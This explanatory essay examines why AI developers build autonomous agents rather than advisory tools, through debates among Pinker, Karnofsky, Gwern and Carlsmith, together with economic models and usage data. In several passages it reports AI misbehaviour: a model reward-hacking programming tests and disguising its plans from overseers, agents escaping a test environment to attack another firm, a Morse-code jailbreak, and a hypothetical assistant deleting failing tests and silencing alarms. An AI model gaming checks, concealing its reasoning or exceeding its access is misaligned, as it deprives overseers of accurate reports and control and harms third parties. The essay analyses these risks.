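# Why developers build AI systems with powerful capabilities, and whether doing so makes catastrophe more likely

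## The question and the distinctions it needs

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train general-purpose AI models and sell access to them. *Frontier models* are the most capable of these at any given time. Since about 2025 the companies have increasingly run them as *agents*, systems that plan and carry out many steps towards a goal by themselves, such as writing and running code or operating other software. Many of the people who build these systems say the systems could cause a catastrophe. Evan Hubinger works at Anthropic, which continues to build such systems, and leads its alignment science, the study of how to make AI systems behave as their developers intend. In September 2026 he put the chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade above 10%, according to *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026).

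Why would people clever enough to build a very powerful AI system give it power without knowing that it is safe? Sceptics can't believe anyone would be so foolish, and conclude that the danger is imaginary. People who already believe in the danger accept that developers are this foolish, and are appalled. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik (2026), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, writes that it is natural to wonder whether people are a death cult if they expect world-destroying AI within three years and build it at full speed anyway.

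### Pinker's objection

Steven Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard, gave the best-known sceptical version in his book *Enlightenment Now* (2018), which was adapted for Popular Science as *We're told to fear robots*. In the field's stock stories, an AI told to maintain the water level behind a dam floods a town, and one told to make paper clips turns the reachable universe into paper clips. Pinker calls these stories self-refuting because they require humans gifted enough to design an all-powerful AI, "yet so moronic" that they put it in charge of everything before anyone has checked what it does. They also require an AI brilliant enough to rewire brains yet too stupid to grasp what people meant. His advice about a malevolent, tamper-proof computer is "Don't build one," and he says real engineers develop AI step by step, test it before they use it and keep adjusting it for safety.

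A year later, Pinker (2019) turned this into a complaint about method in *A response from Steve Pinker to Salon's hit piece on Enlightenment Now*. He had counted Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, on his side, but Russell does worry about poorly designed systems. Pinker replied that Russell imagines an outlandish technology without obvious safeguards and then points out that we must have safeguards. Pinker agrees that we must, but considers the point obvious.

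This is a good argument against the paper-clip story when the story is told as a forecast. Pinker has kept to it. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (Pinker, 2026), addressed to a psychiatrist and blogger who had challenged him to a debate, he stood by his view that most of the doom scenarios are "preposterous".

One factual premise of Pinker's 2018 argument no longer holds, though. He knew of no project at the time to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do most cognitive work as well as people can. Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025), in *The Problem*, describe AI that can do anything a human can as the stated goal of the leading companies. They are campaigners who expect extinction, but readers can accept their account of the companies' stated goals without sharing that expectation. In November 2026 Pinker himself signed *The MisAnthropic Statement*,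 which was published on the 18th (Center for AI Safety, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company*, 2026). Its signatories object that Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could "escape human control, yet races to build it first". Signing it doesn't retract his earlier argument, since he can think the warning overblown and the company reckless. But the signatories are complaining that capable people are racing to build what they themselves call dangerous, which is uncomfortably close to the behaviour that the 2018 argument treated as too foolish to be believable.

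The objection assumes that a single designer, "humans", understands the system well enough to build it and also decides what happens to it. It also assumes that humans give the system control in one deliberate decision, and that testing, if anyone does it, will reveal the danger.

Pinker does not believe that real engineers would hand over control all at once; he attributes that idea to the story he is attacking. His argument therefore shows only that nobody will give a machine total control in a single step. People might still hand over a great deal in small steps, each sensible to the person taking it, with nobody overseeing the total. In a satire, *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, Robbins (2026) similarly notes that Pinker counts the machine's dependence on humans for chips and electricity as a safeguard, while Alexander expects humans to hand over the power.

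The assumption about testing is weaker. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a research agenda discussed by more than 100 conference participants from 11 countries, concludes that tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful ability or behaviour. It mentions a model that reliably gave bomb-building instructions when asked in Morse code. Researchers discovered this only after the model's release.

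### How a frontier model is made, and what it can do

Engineers building a frontier model design a large network of adjustable numbers, called weights, and a procedure for adjusting them. This differs from designing a bridge, the example in Russell's remark, quoted by Pinker, that civil engineers do not speak of building bridges that don't fall down; they just call it building bridges. In the first stage, *pretraining*, the model repeatedly predicts the next fragment of a word in text on the scale of the whole web. The procedure shifts the weights to give the fragment that actually came next a higher probability. Song and colleagues say this is often the most expensive stage, and the one in which a model forms its core knowledge. Developers then apply *reinforcement learning*. They give the model tasks, such as repairing a broken program, and let it make many attempts. A checker scores each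 attempt, for example by testing the repaired program, and the procedure makes high-scoring kinds of attempt more likely, so the model can learn to repair programs without anyone writing down how at any stage.

The procedure strengthens whatever raises the score, including cheating. Getting a high score in a way that the task's designers did not intend is called *reward hacking*. Song and colleagues describe a model that wrote "let's hack" and then produced code that passed the tests without solving the problem. When its developer trained it to stop making such plans, it learned to disguise them. This matters for Pinker's second premise, the brilliant imbecile, because nothing in the episode looks like a failure to understand the task.

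AI systems have improved faster than most people expected, including Pinker. Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, recalls a dispute from 2022, when OpenAI's GPT-3 could not reliably work out how many trophies are on a table after someone puts down two and adds another. Pinker guessed that bigger models would not get past such failures. GPT-4 did the sum easily, and by October 2026 an internal OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics, followed the next month. Vitalik describes the pace as going from chatbots in 2024 to that proof in 2026. In software, agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex were already automating tasks of several hours in 2025, according to Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It,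 Everyone Dies*. By March 2026, they add, Anthropic had "stumbled upon" the hacking ability of a nation state in its model Mythos. The comparison with a nation state is theirs, and they argue for a very high estimate of the danger, but the past two years still make it hard to conclude that the systems are weak.

### Capability, propensity, autonomy and access

Whether a capable AI system is dangerous depends on more than its capabilities. Suppose an online shop uses an AI coding assistant whose underlying model never changes. At first, an engineer describes a bug, the assistant suggests a few lines of code, and the engineer decides whether to paste them in. After some months, the engineers let the assistant apply the fix itself, run the tests and save the result to the shared code. A year later, it runs the company's servers. It watches for faults overnight, restarts machines, changes settings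 and rents extra computing power when traffic rises.

A system's *capability* is what it can do when it tries, whether or not it ever does. The assistant that only suggests fixes could already write a script to wipe the customer database, even though nobody has asked it to, so its capability is the same in all three roles. Capability is also hard to measure, since the assistant may fail a test that it could have passed if the testers had asked differently.

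*Propensity* is what a system tends to do when it has the ability and the chance. Suppose reinforcement learning has left the assistant with a habit of occasionally deleting a test that keeps failing instead of fixing the bug. Most engineers could do the same, but few make a practice of it. Song and colleagues want evaluators to assess both things: capability to find out whether a hazard exists, and propensity to find out how likely the harm is. They call the science of doing so "nascent". In the Morse code case, the model had bomb-making knowledge all along, but its tendency to refuse failed in one format that nobody had tried before release.

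Pinker draws this distinction. He writes, "Being smart is not the same as wanting something," and uses the point against people who infer from a machine's intelligence that it will want to conquer us. He is right that this doesn't follow, but neither does the reassuring conclusion that a more intelligent machine will behave well. If goals are separate from intelligence, making an assistant smarter doesn't by itself make it leave the tests alone.

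*Autonomy* is how much a system does without a person approving each step, and *access* is the set of tools, accounts, networks and money it can reach. The two often increase together, but they don't have to. An assistant with the password to every server might still need a person to approve each command, while another might work unsupervised all night on a copy of the code that is isolated from every other system.

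Now follow the bad habit through the three roles. While the assistant only suggests, the engineer reads "delete this test", snorts and declines. Once it applies its own fixes, the deletion goes into the shared code among forty other changes, and perhaps somebody spots it the following week. When it runs the servers, the nearest thing to a failing test is an alarm that won't stop ringing, and at three in the morning the assistant switches off the alarm. Capability and propensity have not moved at all. People gave the system more autonomy and more access, and a nuisance became an outage. (They had their reasons, and whether a *tool AI*, which only advises, could have served them as well is an old debate.)

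### Three decisions, often by different people

The phrase "building a powerful system" conflates decisions about what to train, what to connect it to, and whom to release it to. In the shop's case, an AI developer trained the model, perhaps a year before anyone at the shop had heard of it, and the developer's executives chose to sell it to businesses. An engineer at the shop connected it to the shared code, and a manager who was pleased with the results later gave it access to the servers.

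Several people can together give a system power without knowing that it is safe, even if none of them is stupid. The developer tested the model, but not on this company's servers. The engineer checked its suggestions, which were mostly good. The manager relied on the developer and the engineer.

Recent events also show that these decisions are separate. Anthropic discovered Mythos's hacking ability only after training it. In April 2026 it announced Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations the model so that they could secure their software. Yudkowsky and colleagues describe the project as an attempt to prevent a cybersecurity crisis. When Anthropic made this decision about release, it knew something it had not known when it decided to train the model. At OpenAI the decision that mattered was about connection. In *We Have Failed Our First Collective AI Safety Challenge*, Millar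 (2026) recounts OpenAI's admission in July that its agents had broken out of what should have been a secure test environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, another AI firm. The agents were doing OpenAI's own tests, so an outside company suffered harm without anyone having released anything to it. A developer that publishes a model's weights for anyone to download makes a single, irreversible decision about release and leaves all the decisions about connection to strangers.

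Divided responsibility does not by itself produce disasters. Airlines, aircraft makers and air traffic controllers divide it every day. The person who decides last can also still refuse, as Anthropic partly did with Mythos. But when responsibility is divided, a disaster need not involve the single foolish act Pinker describes, so we can't take comfort in the idea that no sensible person would commit it.

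### What counts as a catastrophe, and who intends it

A *catastrophic failure* is an event that an AI system causes or makes possible, and that brings mass deaths, very large economic damage or lasting loss of human control. (Some laws define a similar term with specific figures.) An online shop losing its database would not qualify, however serious the loss was for the shop. Song and colleagues similarly reserve "loss of control" for cases with no clear path to regaining it, whether people let control slip away or a system actively undermines their efforts to keep it. OpenAI lost control of its agents in the everyday sense, but it regained control, and the episode was not a catastrophe.

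The percentages in public debate mostly concern something narrower than catastrophic failure. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, over half of whom saw at least a 10% chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Hubinger's figure covers only extinction within ten years. Alexander's own figure is also for extinction, and *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026) reports it as between one in five and one in three. None of these figures would include an AI-assisted attack that left a continent without electricity for a month, though that would be a catastrophic failure. They are also people's judgements, not rates calculated from a record of similar events.

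Catastrophes also differ in whether anyone intended them. In *misuse*, a person intends the harm and uses an AI system to help cause it, while in *undirected harm* no person intends it. Pinker made this distinction in his contribution to Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015). He doubted that intelligent machines would want to take over but granted that one can imagine a malevolent human releasing a battalion of robots. Franzen worries mainly about such humans. Both kinds of harm were in the news in September 2026. On the 10th, by Millar's account, Anthropic reported that people had repeatedly got round its safeguards to attempt cyberattacks, mass surveillance and weapons development, often with success. On the 18th, Google announced that its Gemini models had unknowingly hacked three companies in May.

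Harm is misuse if someone intends it and undirected if no one does, even when a person gave the instruction that led to it. If a thief with a stolen login tells a shop's assistant to copy out the customers' card numbers, that is misuse. If the manager tells it to cut the storage bill and it deletes the backups, the harm is undirected. The thief needs only a capable assistant that does as he says, so preventing misuse depends mostly on who can use the system and what it refuses to do. The backups are lost because the system has a bad propensity and enough autonomy and access to act on it, which can happen even in a company that has never given an outsider access to the model. Pinker's objection that a brilliant system would not be so imbecilic as to misunderstand its instructions does not apply to misuse like the thief's, because the assistant understood what he wanted.

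## Why systems that act are worth more than systems that advise

The manager who lost the backups would still have them if the assistant could only have recommended deleting them. Someone would have read the recommendation and, with luck, said no. So there seems to be a cheap way to avoid most undirected harm: build AI that gives advice, and let people do everything else. (It would do less about misuse, since a thief can act on good advice too.)

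### Karnofsky's proposal

Holden Karnofsky made the best-known case for building AI that advises rather than acts. In 2012 he helped to run GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors. Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, explained why he would not recommend the Singularity Institute, a charity that worried about superhuman AI with the wrong goals. He objected that the institute took it for granted that such an AI would be an agent, and he offered Google Maps as an example of the alternative. Google Maps compares possible routes, scores them for distance and likely traffic, and shows the driver the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can ask for another. The software doesn't drive the car, and it has no goal that deceiving the driver would serve.

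A tool and an agent both start by calculating which action would score best on some measure, given the available data. The agent then carries out that action, while the tool displays it along with its likely consequences and the alternatives. Karnofsky observed that in nearly all software at the time, programmers could separate the calculation from the step that carries out the action, and could therefore leave that step out. He thought a tool "ought to be our default picture" of AGI. He expected it to be extraordinarily useful and far safer than an agent, and thought people could inspect its reasoning.

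Karnofsky argued that a tool that needs more data can tell people what to collect and why. Programmers can also remove particular steps of human review once experience shows that this part of the process works as intended. People who want AI that improves itself, he said, can run a tool through a fixed number of rounds of improvement and stop with a better tool. When some people told him that programmers would build agents anyway, to gain power before rival teams did, he replied that such programmers would be ignoring conventional wisdom about safety out of "shortsighted greed", and that the remedy was security measures to stop them.

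That reply, like Pinker's argument, mistakenly treats the decision to let an AI act as one reckless step by an unusually reckless person. Karnofsky's own remark about removing review steps one at a time describes the process much better.

### People as the slow step

Gwern Branwen, an independent researcher, replied in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay from about 2016 that he has since revised. He argues that agents will beat tools both economically and intellectually.

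The economic argument rests on Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. As engineers speed up one part of a process, the unchanged parts take up a larger share of the total time, so each further speedup helps less. Gwern applies this to high-frequency trading, in which firms compete to buy and sell within fractions of a second. If a human overseer accounts for half the delay in each decision, improving the algorithm can't make decisions more than twice as fast.

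The same thing happens in slower jobs. Suppose a job takes eight hours of work and two hours of review, and an AI does the work twenty times faster.

| How the job is done | Work (hours) | Review (hours) | Total (hours) | Speed gain | Review's share of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person works, full review | 8 | 2 | 10 | 1 | 20% |
| Person works, short review | 8 | 0.2 | 8.2 | 1.2 | 2% |
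| AI works, full review | 0.4 | 2 | 2.4 | 4.2 | 83% |
| AI works instantly, full review | 0 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 100% |
| AI works, short review | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 16.7 | 33% |

With the full two-hour review, the gain can never exceed fivefold, however fast the AI becomes. Cutting the review to 0.2 hours raises the gain to nearly seventeenfold. Before the AI arrived, the same cut saved 1.8 hours out of ten, or 18%, and a manager might well have decided that careful checking was worth the extra time. Now it saves 1.8 hours out of 2.4, or 75%. The proportional saving is about four times as large, so a manager who is just as careful as before will be more tempted to make the cut.

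The incentive is even stronger if several copies of the AI work on different jobs while one person reviews the results, because then only the person's hours limit the output. Someone who used to spend ten hours on each job can finish five times as many by spending two hours on each, or fifty times as many by spending 12 minutes.

### When dropping the review pays

None of this justifies dropping the review, since it presumably catches something. Suppose a developer uses the AI on its own jobs and pays reviewers $100 an hour, so the shorter review saves $180 a job. Suppose the shorter review also misses one extra disaster in every thousand jobs. Each disaster does $1 million of damage. The developer bears $100,000 of that in repairs and lost business, and other people bear the rest.

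The extra disasters then cost the developer an average of $100 a job. The developer saves $180 a job, so it comes out $80 ahead. But the disasters cost society as a whole $1,000 a job, so even after the $180 saving, society is $820 worse off.

Cutting review pays the developer when the saving is larger than *its own share* of the extra expected harm. It pays society only when the saving is larger than *all* of that harm. In this example, any saving between $100 and $1,000 a job will lead a developer that simply follows its own interest to make society poorer. The share also tends to be smallest for the worst accidents, because a company can't pay out more than it owns. (The gap can run the other way. If customers enjoy most of the time saved and the developer gets all the blame, the developer may keep a review that everyone would be better off without.)

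Making developers pay for all the harm their systems cause would give them reason to take all of it into account, but it would not help if they misjudged the risk. In 2012, faulty software nearly bankrupted the trading firm Knight Capital. The firm was losing its own money, so it had every reason to be careful. Gwern is unsurprised by the failure, arguing that no firm in that business could stay profitable with many people in the loop, so when something went wrong it was hard for anyone to work out the problem and step in.

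Sometimes human review catches no errors. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of chess programs, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to check for blunders. Later, players let the program do most of the playing and picked among its suggestions. According to Gwern, from about 2007 human mistakes, including clicking on the wrong square, increasingly decided games. Removing the human from a task like this benefits the developer and everyone else.

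The hard cases are in between, where a person could still catch a rare and terrible mistake but usually has nothing to do. People check a system less and less when it is nearly always right. Gwern reports that the US Air Force struggled to keep enough pilots to oversee its drones, and that there were signs the pressure was leading them to approve decisions without scrutiny. He grants that regulation, fear of rare disasters and worries about someone hacking a whole fleet may slow or stop the adoption of agents in some places, but he expects that the pressure to adopt them will never go away.

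### Does acting make a system cleverer?

Gwern thinks his other argument, that agents learn and reason better, matters more. If he is right, a developer that wants only good advice should still build an agent.

Suppose a system has to find, to within one degree, the temperature between 0 and 1,000 degrees at which a component fails. If it learns from tests that somebody else ran at random temperatures, it will need about a thousand of them. If it can choose the tests, it can try 500 degrees, then 250 or 750 depending on the result, and keep halving the range until it has the answer after ten tests. Gwern cites a general result that, on a simple problem, a learner that takes whatever data it gets needs a number of examples proportional to 1/ε to reach an error of ε, while one that picks its own examples needs a number proportional to log(1/ε).

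On harder problems, data that a system didn't collect itself may contain nothing useful. A robot arm that moves at random will almost never grip a cup, so a system can learn almost nothing about gripping from a large record of random movements. The arm has to try something, get a little closer and try again. AlphaGo, the Go-playing program from Google's DeepMind, first learned to predict the moves in a collection of human games, which made it about as good as a professional. It then surpassed all human players by playing against itself, partly because it reached positions that no one in the collection had played.

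Gwern also has a short proof that an agent is never worse than a tool, because an agent can always choose to only give advice. He notes that this holds only if the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. The proof covers only performance, and an agent can also do more harm than a tool because it can do more things.

In his argument about intelligence, Gwern counts almost anything as an action, including concentrating on one part of an image and spending longer on a hard question. A system that does these things is still a tool in Karnofsky's sense, because a person decides what to do with the answer. Karnofsky even allowed a tool to take a fixed set of safe actions to collect data. So Gwern hasn't shown that a good adviser must be free to act on the outside world.

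The best AI advisers will probably be trained by acting, whether on a Go board or in a practice copy of a company's code. Such a system can already act by the time anyone sells it as an adviser, and turning it into an agent takes only a password and permission. Karnofsky was counting on programmers to leave out the step in which the system carries out its own advice. With a system like this, they would have to keep leaving that step out every year, while the savings from including it grew.

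### Carlsmith's three reasons

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joseph Carlsmith, who worked at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, asked whether people would have strong incentives to build AI agents more worrying than one that books restaurant tables. The question was one step in his argument that AI might permanently disempower humanity. He had in mind systems that make and carry out plans, and that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, hacking or military strategy. They would also have what he calls *strategic awareness*, meaning that they would understand, about as well as people do, what would follow if they gained more computing power or tried to stop someone switching them off, and would use that understanding in their plans.

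One of his three reasons to expect such systems is that they are useful. Selling a product or running an experiment requires choosing actions by their likely results, often in unfamiliar conditions with few chances to try again. A system that can't do this can't do much of what people want done.

Another reason is that the available techniques may favour these capabilities even where the job does not need them. Developers lack training data for most useful tasks, so the cheapest way to automate many of them may be to train one general system that picks up new tasks quickly. Training on text from the internet also makes it hard to keep a system ignorant of its own situation. In Carlsmith's analogy, if the cheapest tables are made of flammable wood, people have an incentive to make flammable tables, even if buyers would pay just as much for fireproof ones.

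A system could also learn to plan as a by-product of being trained only to do something else, such as predict text, and its developer might not notice.

Carlsmith also raises objections to his own argument. Translating a document or classifying a protein doesn't seem to require planning. Specialised workers may need less understanding of the wider world than general ones. The dangers of systems that plan should deter some buyers, and so might the possibility that these systems matter morally. He also says that people have a poor record of inferring that AI will need an ability because humans use it for the same task. For example, in 2021 nobody could say whether DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft did high-level planning, though one might have expected the game to require it.

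Carlsmith suggests that a company could automate its chief executive's work on long-term strategy with several systems, none of which plans by itself. One would generate plans, another would predict their effect on earnings, a third would predict whether a panel of human judges would call them legal and ethical, and a fourth would break the chosen plan into tasks. People could do some of these jobs, which would give them a useful check. But Carlsmith concedes that the whole arrangement still plans, and that people would slow it down as the other parts got faster, which is the same problem that review poses.

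Carlsmith gives the most weight to usefulness, and says he would be substantially reassured if planning systems turned out not to be uniquely useful for the tasks people want done. Nothing since 2021 has given that reassurance. Customers have paid for agents that plan, and programmers were among the first to do so, although he had thought it unclear whether programming needed planning.

### How much agents might be worth

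Tobias Sytsma of RAND, an American research organisation, tried to put a number on the difference. Sytsma (2025), in *Quantifying AI’s Economic Potential*, compares two imaginary economies from 2025 to 2045. In Tool World, AI only makes people more productive. In Agent World, AI can replace workers and researchers entirely, and companies can create more of them by buying more computers. He writes output as

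Tool World: Y = K^α × (A × L)^(1−α)

Agent World: Y = K^α × (A × (L + ωN))^(1−α)

where Y is output, K is capital such as buildings and machines, A is the level of technology, L is the number of human workers and N is the number of agents. Each agent does the work of ω people, and α, the share of output that goes to capital, is 0.35.

The results follow from that extra term. The number of human workers grows by less than 1% a year regardless of investment, while the number of agents grows with the stock of computing hardware. Sytsma assumes hardware prices fall by 15% a year until they reach a hundredth of their 2025 level. Similarly, in research, tools make each human researcher between 10% and 90% more productive, while agents add to the number of researchers. The additional researchers matter because new ideas get harder to find as knowledge accumulates.

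Nobody knows the right value of ω, or of several other quantities, so Sytsma drew them at random from wide ranges and ran the calculation 1,000 times. In these runs, the economy grew by an average of 1.8% a year without AI, 2.0% with tools and 5.8% with agents. By 2045 the agent economy was on average 3.55 times the size of the tool economy.

A few runs with explosive growth raise that last figure considerably. The median growth rate in Agent World was 4.6%. After twenty years, an economy growing at 4.6% is about 1.65 times as large as one growing at 2.0%, which is still a large difference but less than half the headline one. In about 2% of runs the tool economy grew faster, because the agents were inefficient and short of computing power.

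Sytsma builds Gwern's argument into his assumptions, so these figures don't test it. He assumes that the human population limits Tool World but not Agent World. He also assumes that an agent is at least as productive as an average worker, that agents can fully substitute for people, that the change causes no unemployment or political backlash, and that somebody has already made the agents safe. He is open about these assumptions and calls the result an upper bound, not a prediction. It's a reasonable estimate of how large the gains might look to someone who expects agents to work.

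Sytsma then estimates how much Tool World's extra safety and stability would need to be worth to make up for its slower growth. Counting only the years to 2045, they would need to be worth between 1.2 and 2.8 times the annual output of 2025, depending on the decision-maker's attitude to risk. If the difference in growth continued after 2045, the range would rise to between 2.4 and 7.7 times. He calls the lower bar relatively modest, given that the harm in question could include human extinction. A government that counted the whole of a possible catastrophe could therefore choose tools, but a developer considers its own revenue and its own share of the harm, and can easily choose agents on the same evidence.

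### How much autonomy people grant

There is now some direct evidence of how closely people supervise an agent when they can choose. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions with the company's models, many of them through its coding agent, Claude Code. By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, so it starts out close to Karnofsky's tool, and users decide whether to keep it that way.

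People with fewer than 50 sessions of experience let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Some of that difference may arise because people who distrust the agent are less likely to reach their 750th session. But the longest stretches of uninterrupted work also grew, with the 99.9th percentile rising from under 25 minutes in the autumn of 2025 to over 45 minutes by early January 2026. This growth didn't jump when Anthropic released new models, which suggests that people were trusting the agent with more of what it could already do. The typical stretch still lasted only about 45 seconds.

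Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for newer users. Instead of approving everything in advance, they now watched the agent and stepped in. In the arithmetic above, that looks more like cutting review time to 0.2 hours than eliminating it.

Anthropic also looked at individual actions outside Claude Code, by agents that other companies had built on its models. People were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex, such as writing a compiler or finding unknown security flaws. Anthropic says this is partly because approving each step becomes impractical when a task has many steps. Complex tasks aren't necessarily dangerous, but finding unknown security flaws is clearly one that people should oversee.

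An estimated 73% of actions seemed to have a person in the loop, and only 0.8% seemed irreversible. Anthropic's model Claude made these estimates from limited information, and Anthropic sells agents. The figures are still some evidence that people had not abandoned supervision by early 2026. Use has kept growing since then. In a study of sessions up to April 2026, Anthropic reported that the share of projects on the code-sharing site GitHub with signs of coding agents had more than doubled since late 2025.

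### Reasons to expect weaker pressure

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler argued that very capable AI does not have to take the form of an agent. He expected a growing collection of AI services, each doing a bounded job such as translating, designing a circuit or checking the design. Together they could do whatever a general agent could do, and agents would be one kind of product among many. Someone who wants a translation has no use for a translator with plans of its own, so on this view the market would not push towards general agents, and people could inspect the work at many more points.

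This argument is persuasive for translation, but less so for a customer who wants to tell a system "make me money" and leave it to work unattended. A well-organised economy may not need such a product, but many people would buy one.

The AI services Drexler described now exist, but in a form that doesn't fully support either side of the debate. The same general model translates, writes code and checks designs, so separate narrow systems did not win out. Yet companies mostly sell that model for bounded jobs and increasingly combine many copies of it. Anthropic notes that many of the most sophisticated agents in 2025 were single conversations, and that by early 2026 some systems had several agents running for hours. Such systems do have the hoped-for extra inspection points, but people have to do the inspecting, which is slow.

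Katja Grace, who studies the arguments about AI risk, raises a different doubt in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022). She points out that "goal-directed" can mean several things, and that the kind of goal-directedness economic pressure favours may not be the kind that implies a zealous drive to control the universe. An accounts department wants an agent that will close the books by Friday, chase the missing invoices and then stop. It has no reason to pay extra for one that would resist being switched off in order to keep working.

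That is a good objection to inferring "agents will seize power" directly from "agents are profitable". But developers still have reason to give agents autonomy and access, because an accounts agent needs passwords and has to work without constant approval. Agents given limited tasks can also go beyond them, as when OpenAI agents that were only supposed to be doing tests attacked Hugging Face in July 2026.

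The most practical reason for weaker pressure is that agents make mistakes, and long tasks give them more chances to make them. Anthropic quotes an estimate by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, that Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, succeeded half the time on tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. If failures occur at a steady rate, it would complete about 33% of eight-hour tasks.

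In the earlier example, this means the AI spends 0.4 hours and the reviewer two, and in two cases out of three a person then has to do the eight hours of work anyway. The average comes to about 7.8 hours, not counting any second review, so the gain falls from 4.2-fold to 1.3-fold. Cutting the review would make no sense here, because two thirds of the work delivered would be faulty.

But if the success rate rises to 95%, the average falls to 2.8 hours, most of it spent on review, and the reviewer finds nothing wrong nineteen times out of twenty. People are again tempted to stop checking. Unreliability therefore counters this temptation only until agents improve, and newer models already handle longer tasks than Opus 4.5 did. Quick automatic checks weaken its effect further. A programmer can run tests in seconds and catch many of an agent's failures without reading its work, which may be one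 reason software engineering accounted for nearly half the agent actions in Anthropic's data.

### The forecasts against the record, 2012 to 2026

Within days of reading Karnofsky, some people foresaw that developers would build agents and correctly identified why. They did so in passing comments in *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a 2012 web forum discussion of his proposal. One reader listed driverless cars, trading algorithms and autopilots, pointed to the advantages of speed, and predicted, "Tools won't remain mere tools for long." Another argued that whoever had the technology for a general tool would also have it for a general agent, and that demand for agents would be no lower than it already was.

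Karnofsky changed his mind within four years. In *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind Over the Last Several Years*, which he wrote for Open Philanthropy in 2016, he said that reinforcement learning might make an effective agent much easier and faster to build than an effective tool. He had also come to think that the inner workings of such systems would be very hard to understand. He still saw some potential in tools, but a greater risk that they would be infeasible.

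Karnofsky's original picture predicted what people would use better than that retreat suggests. The chatbots that made AI famous in the early 2020s answered questions and left the acting to people. In a 2023 forum thread called *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?*, one reader credited Karnofsky with more or less anticipating these chatbots, but concluded that Gwern was right in the end because developers were already turning them into agents as fast as they could. Three years later, that conclusion looks right.

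Gwern's predictions about economics have held up better than his predictions about intelligence. He said that people would become the slow step and that users would remove them, and Anthropic's data show users gradually doing so. He also expected agents to outclass systems that learn passively, but GPT-3 and its successors learned a great deal by predicting text they had no part in choosing. Reinforcement learning then made the models much better at long tasks, so he was partly right, though passive learning took them further than his essay suggested. Gwern has since added that GPT-3, which was trained only to predict text, turned out to be good at imitating agents, which makes the distinction between predictors and agents less clear.

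The tool view's claim about safety has held up poorly. Karnofsky thought a tool would lay out its reasoning openly, and he saw no reason to expect it to present its conclusions deceptively. But developers can't read a modern model's reasoning from its weights, and the model that learned to disguise its plans for cheating on programming tests misled the people checking it. A reviewer who relies on a system's own summary may never learn of an important drawback, even if the system only gives advice.

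His claim that calculating and executing can be separated has held up well. A user of Claude Code can still have it propose every action and wait for approval, so the technology doesn't force anyone to let an agent act unchecked. People do so because approving each action slows them down. A developer that released an agent in 2026 should have expected its customers to stop checking each step, because the prediction had been public for fourteen years and Anthropic had measured the habit in its own users.

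## Abilities nobody asked for, and how well they can be predicted

It is harder to predict what the next model will be able to do than it was to predict that customers, who want to save time, would stop checking every step. Developers make a frontier model better in general, or better at something they can sell, and then find out what else it has learned.

### One stock of knowledge

OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), writes in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers use a variety of methods, but mostly to harness the intelligence that comes from training a single predictor on a very large body of data. A model that translates, writes code and explains tax law can therefore be one predictor, even though it may look like several programs combined.

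Knowledge that applies in many contexts is especially useful for prediction. To predict the next line of a program, a model has to track how the earlier lines changed each variable. The same tracking lets it finish a program, explain it, or find the line where it goes wrong. Because a model has a limited number of weights, training tends to produce shared knowledge that serves all these tasks, and improving that knowledge tends to improve performance on all of them.

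In computer security, the wanted and unwanted skills are closely related. A *vulnerability* is a mistake in a program that lets an outsider make it misbehave, and an *exploit* is code that takes advantage of the mistake. To repair a vulnerability, a programmer has to work out which input triggers it and what the program does next, which is much of what an attacker needs to know.

Biology is similar. A vaccine researcher and someone who wants to start an epidemic may both ask how a virus gets into human cells, which mutations help it escape antibodies and how to grow it in a laboratory. The attacker would still need equipment, materials and laboratory skill, so better answers don't directly produce better weapons. But a developer can't give the model knowledge that only the researcher could use. It can train the model to refuse suspicious requests, which changes the model's propensity to answer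 them but not its capability.

In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) extend the point to other skills. They say that a system that writes better code might write code to copy itself, and one that understands what people prefer might learn to manipulate them. "Might" is the right word, because shared knowledge makes such by-products more likely but doesn't determine which will appear or when. A model can also be excellent at one skill and very poor at a closely related one, as an Anthropic model was in early 2026.

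### Claude Mythos Preview

In March 2026, Anthropic's security researchers wrote that Claude Opus 4.6 was far better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them. It almost never succeeded when they asked it to build exploits by itself. In April, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) described a very different model.

One of their tests used vulnerabilities that Opus 4.6 had found in the web browser Firefox, all since fixed by Firefox's developers. Opus 4.6 had turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When the researchers repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it produced 181 working exploits and got part of the way in 29 more cases. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked Mythos Preview in the evening for a way to take over a program remotely, and had a complete exploit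 by morning.

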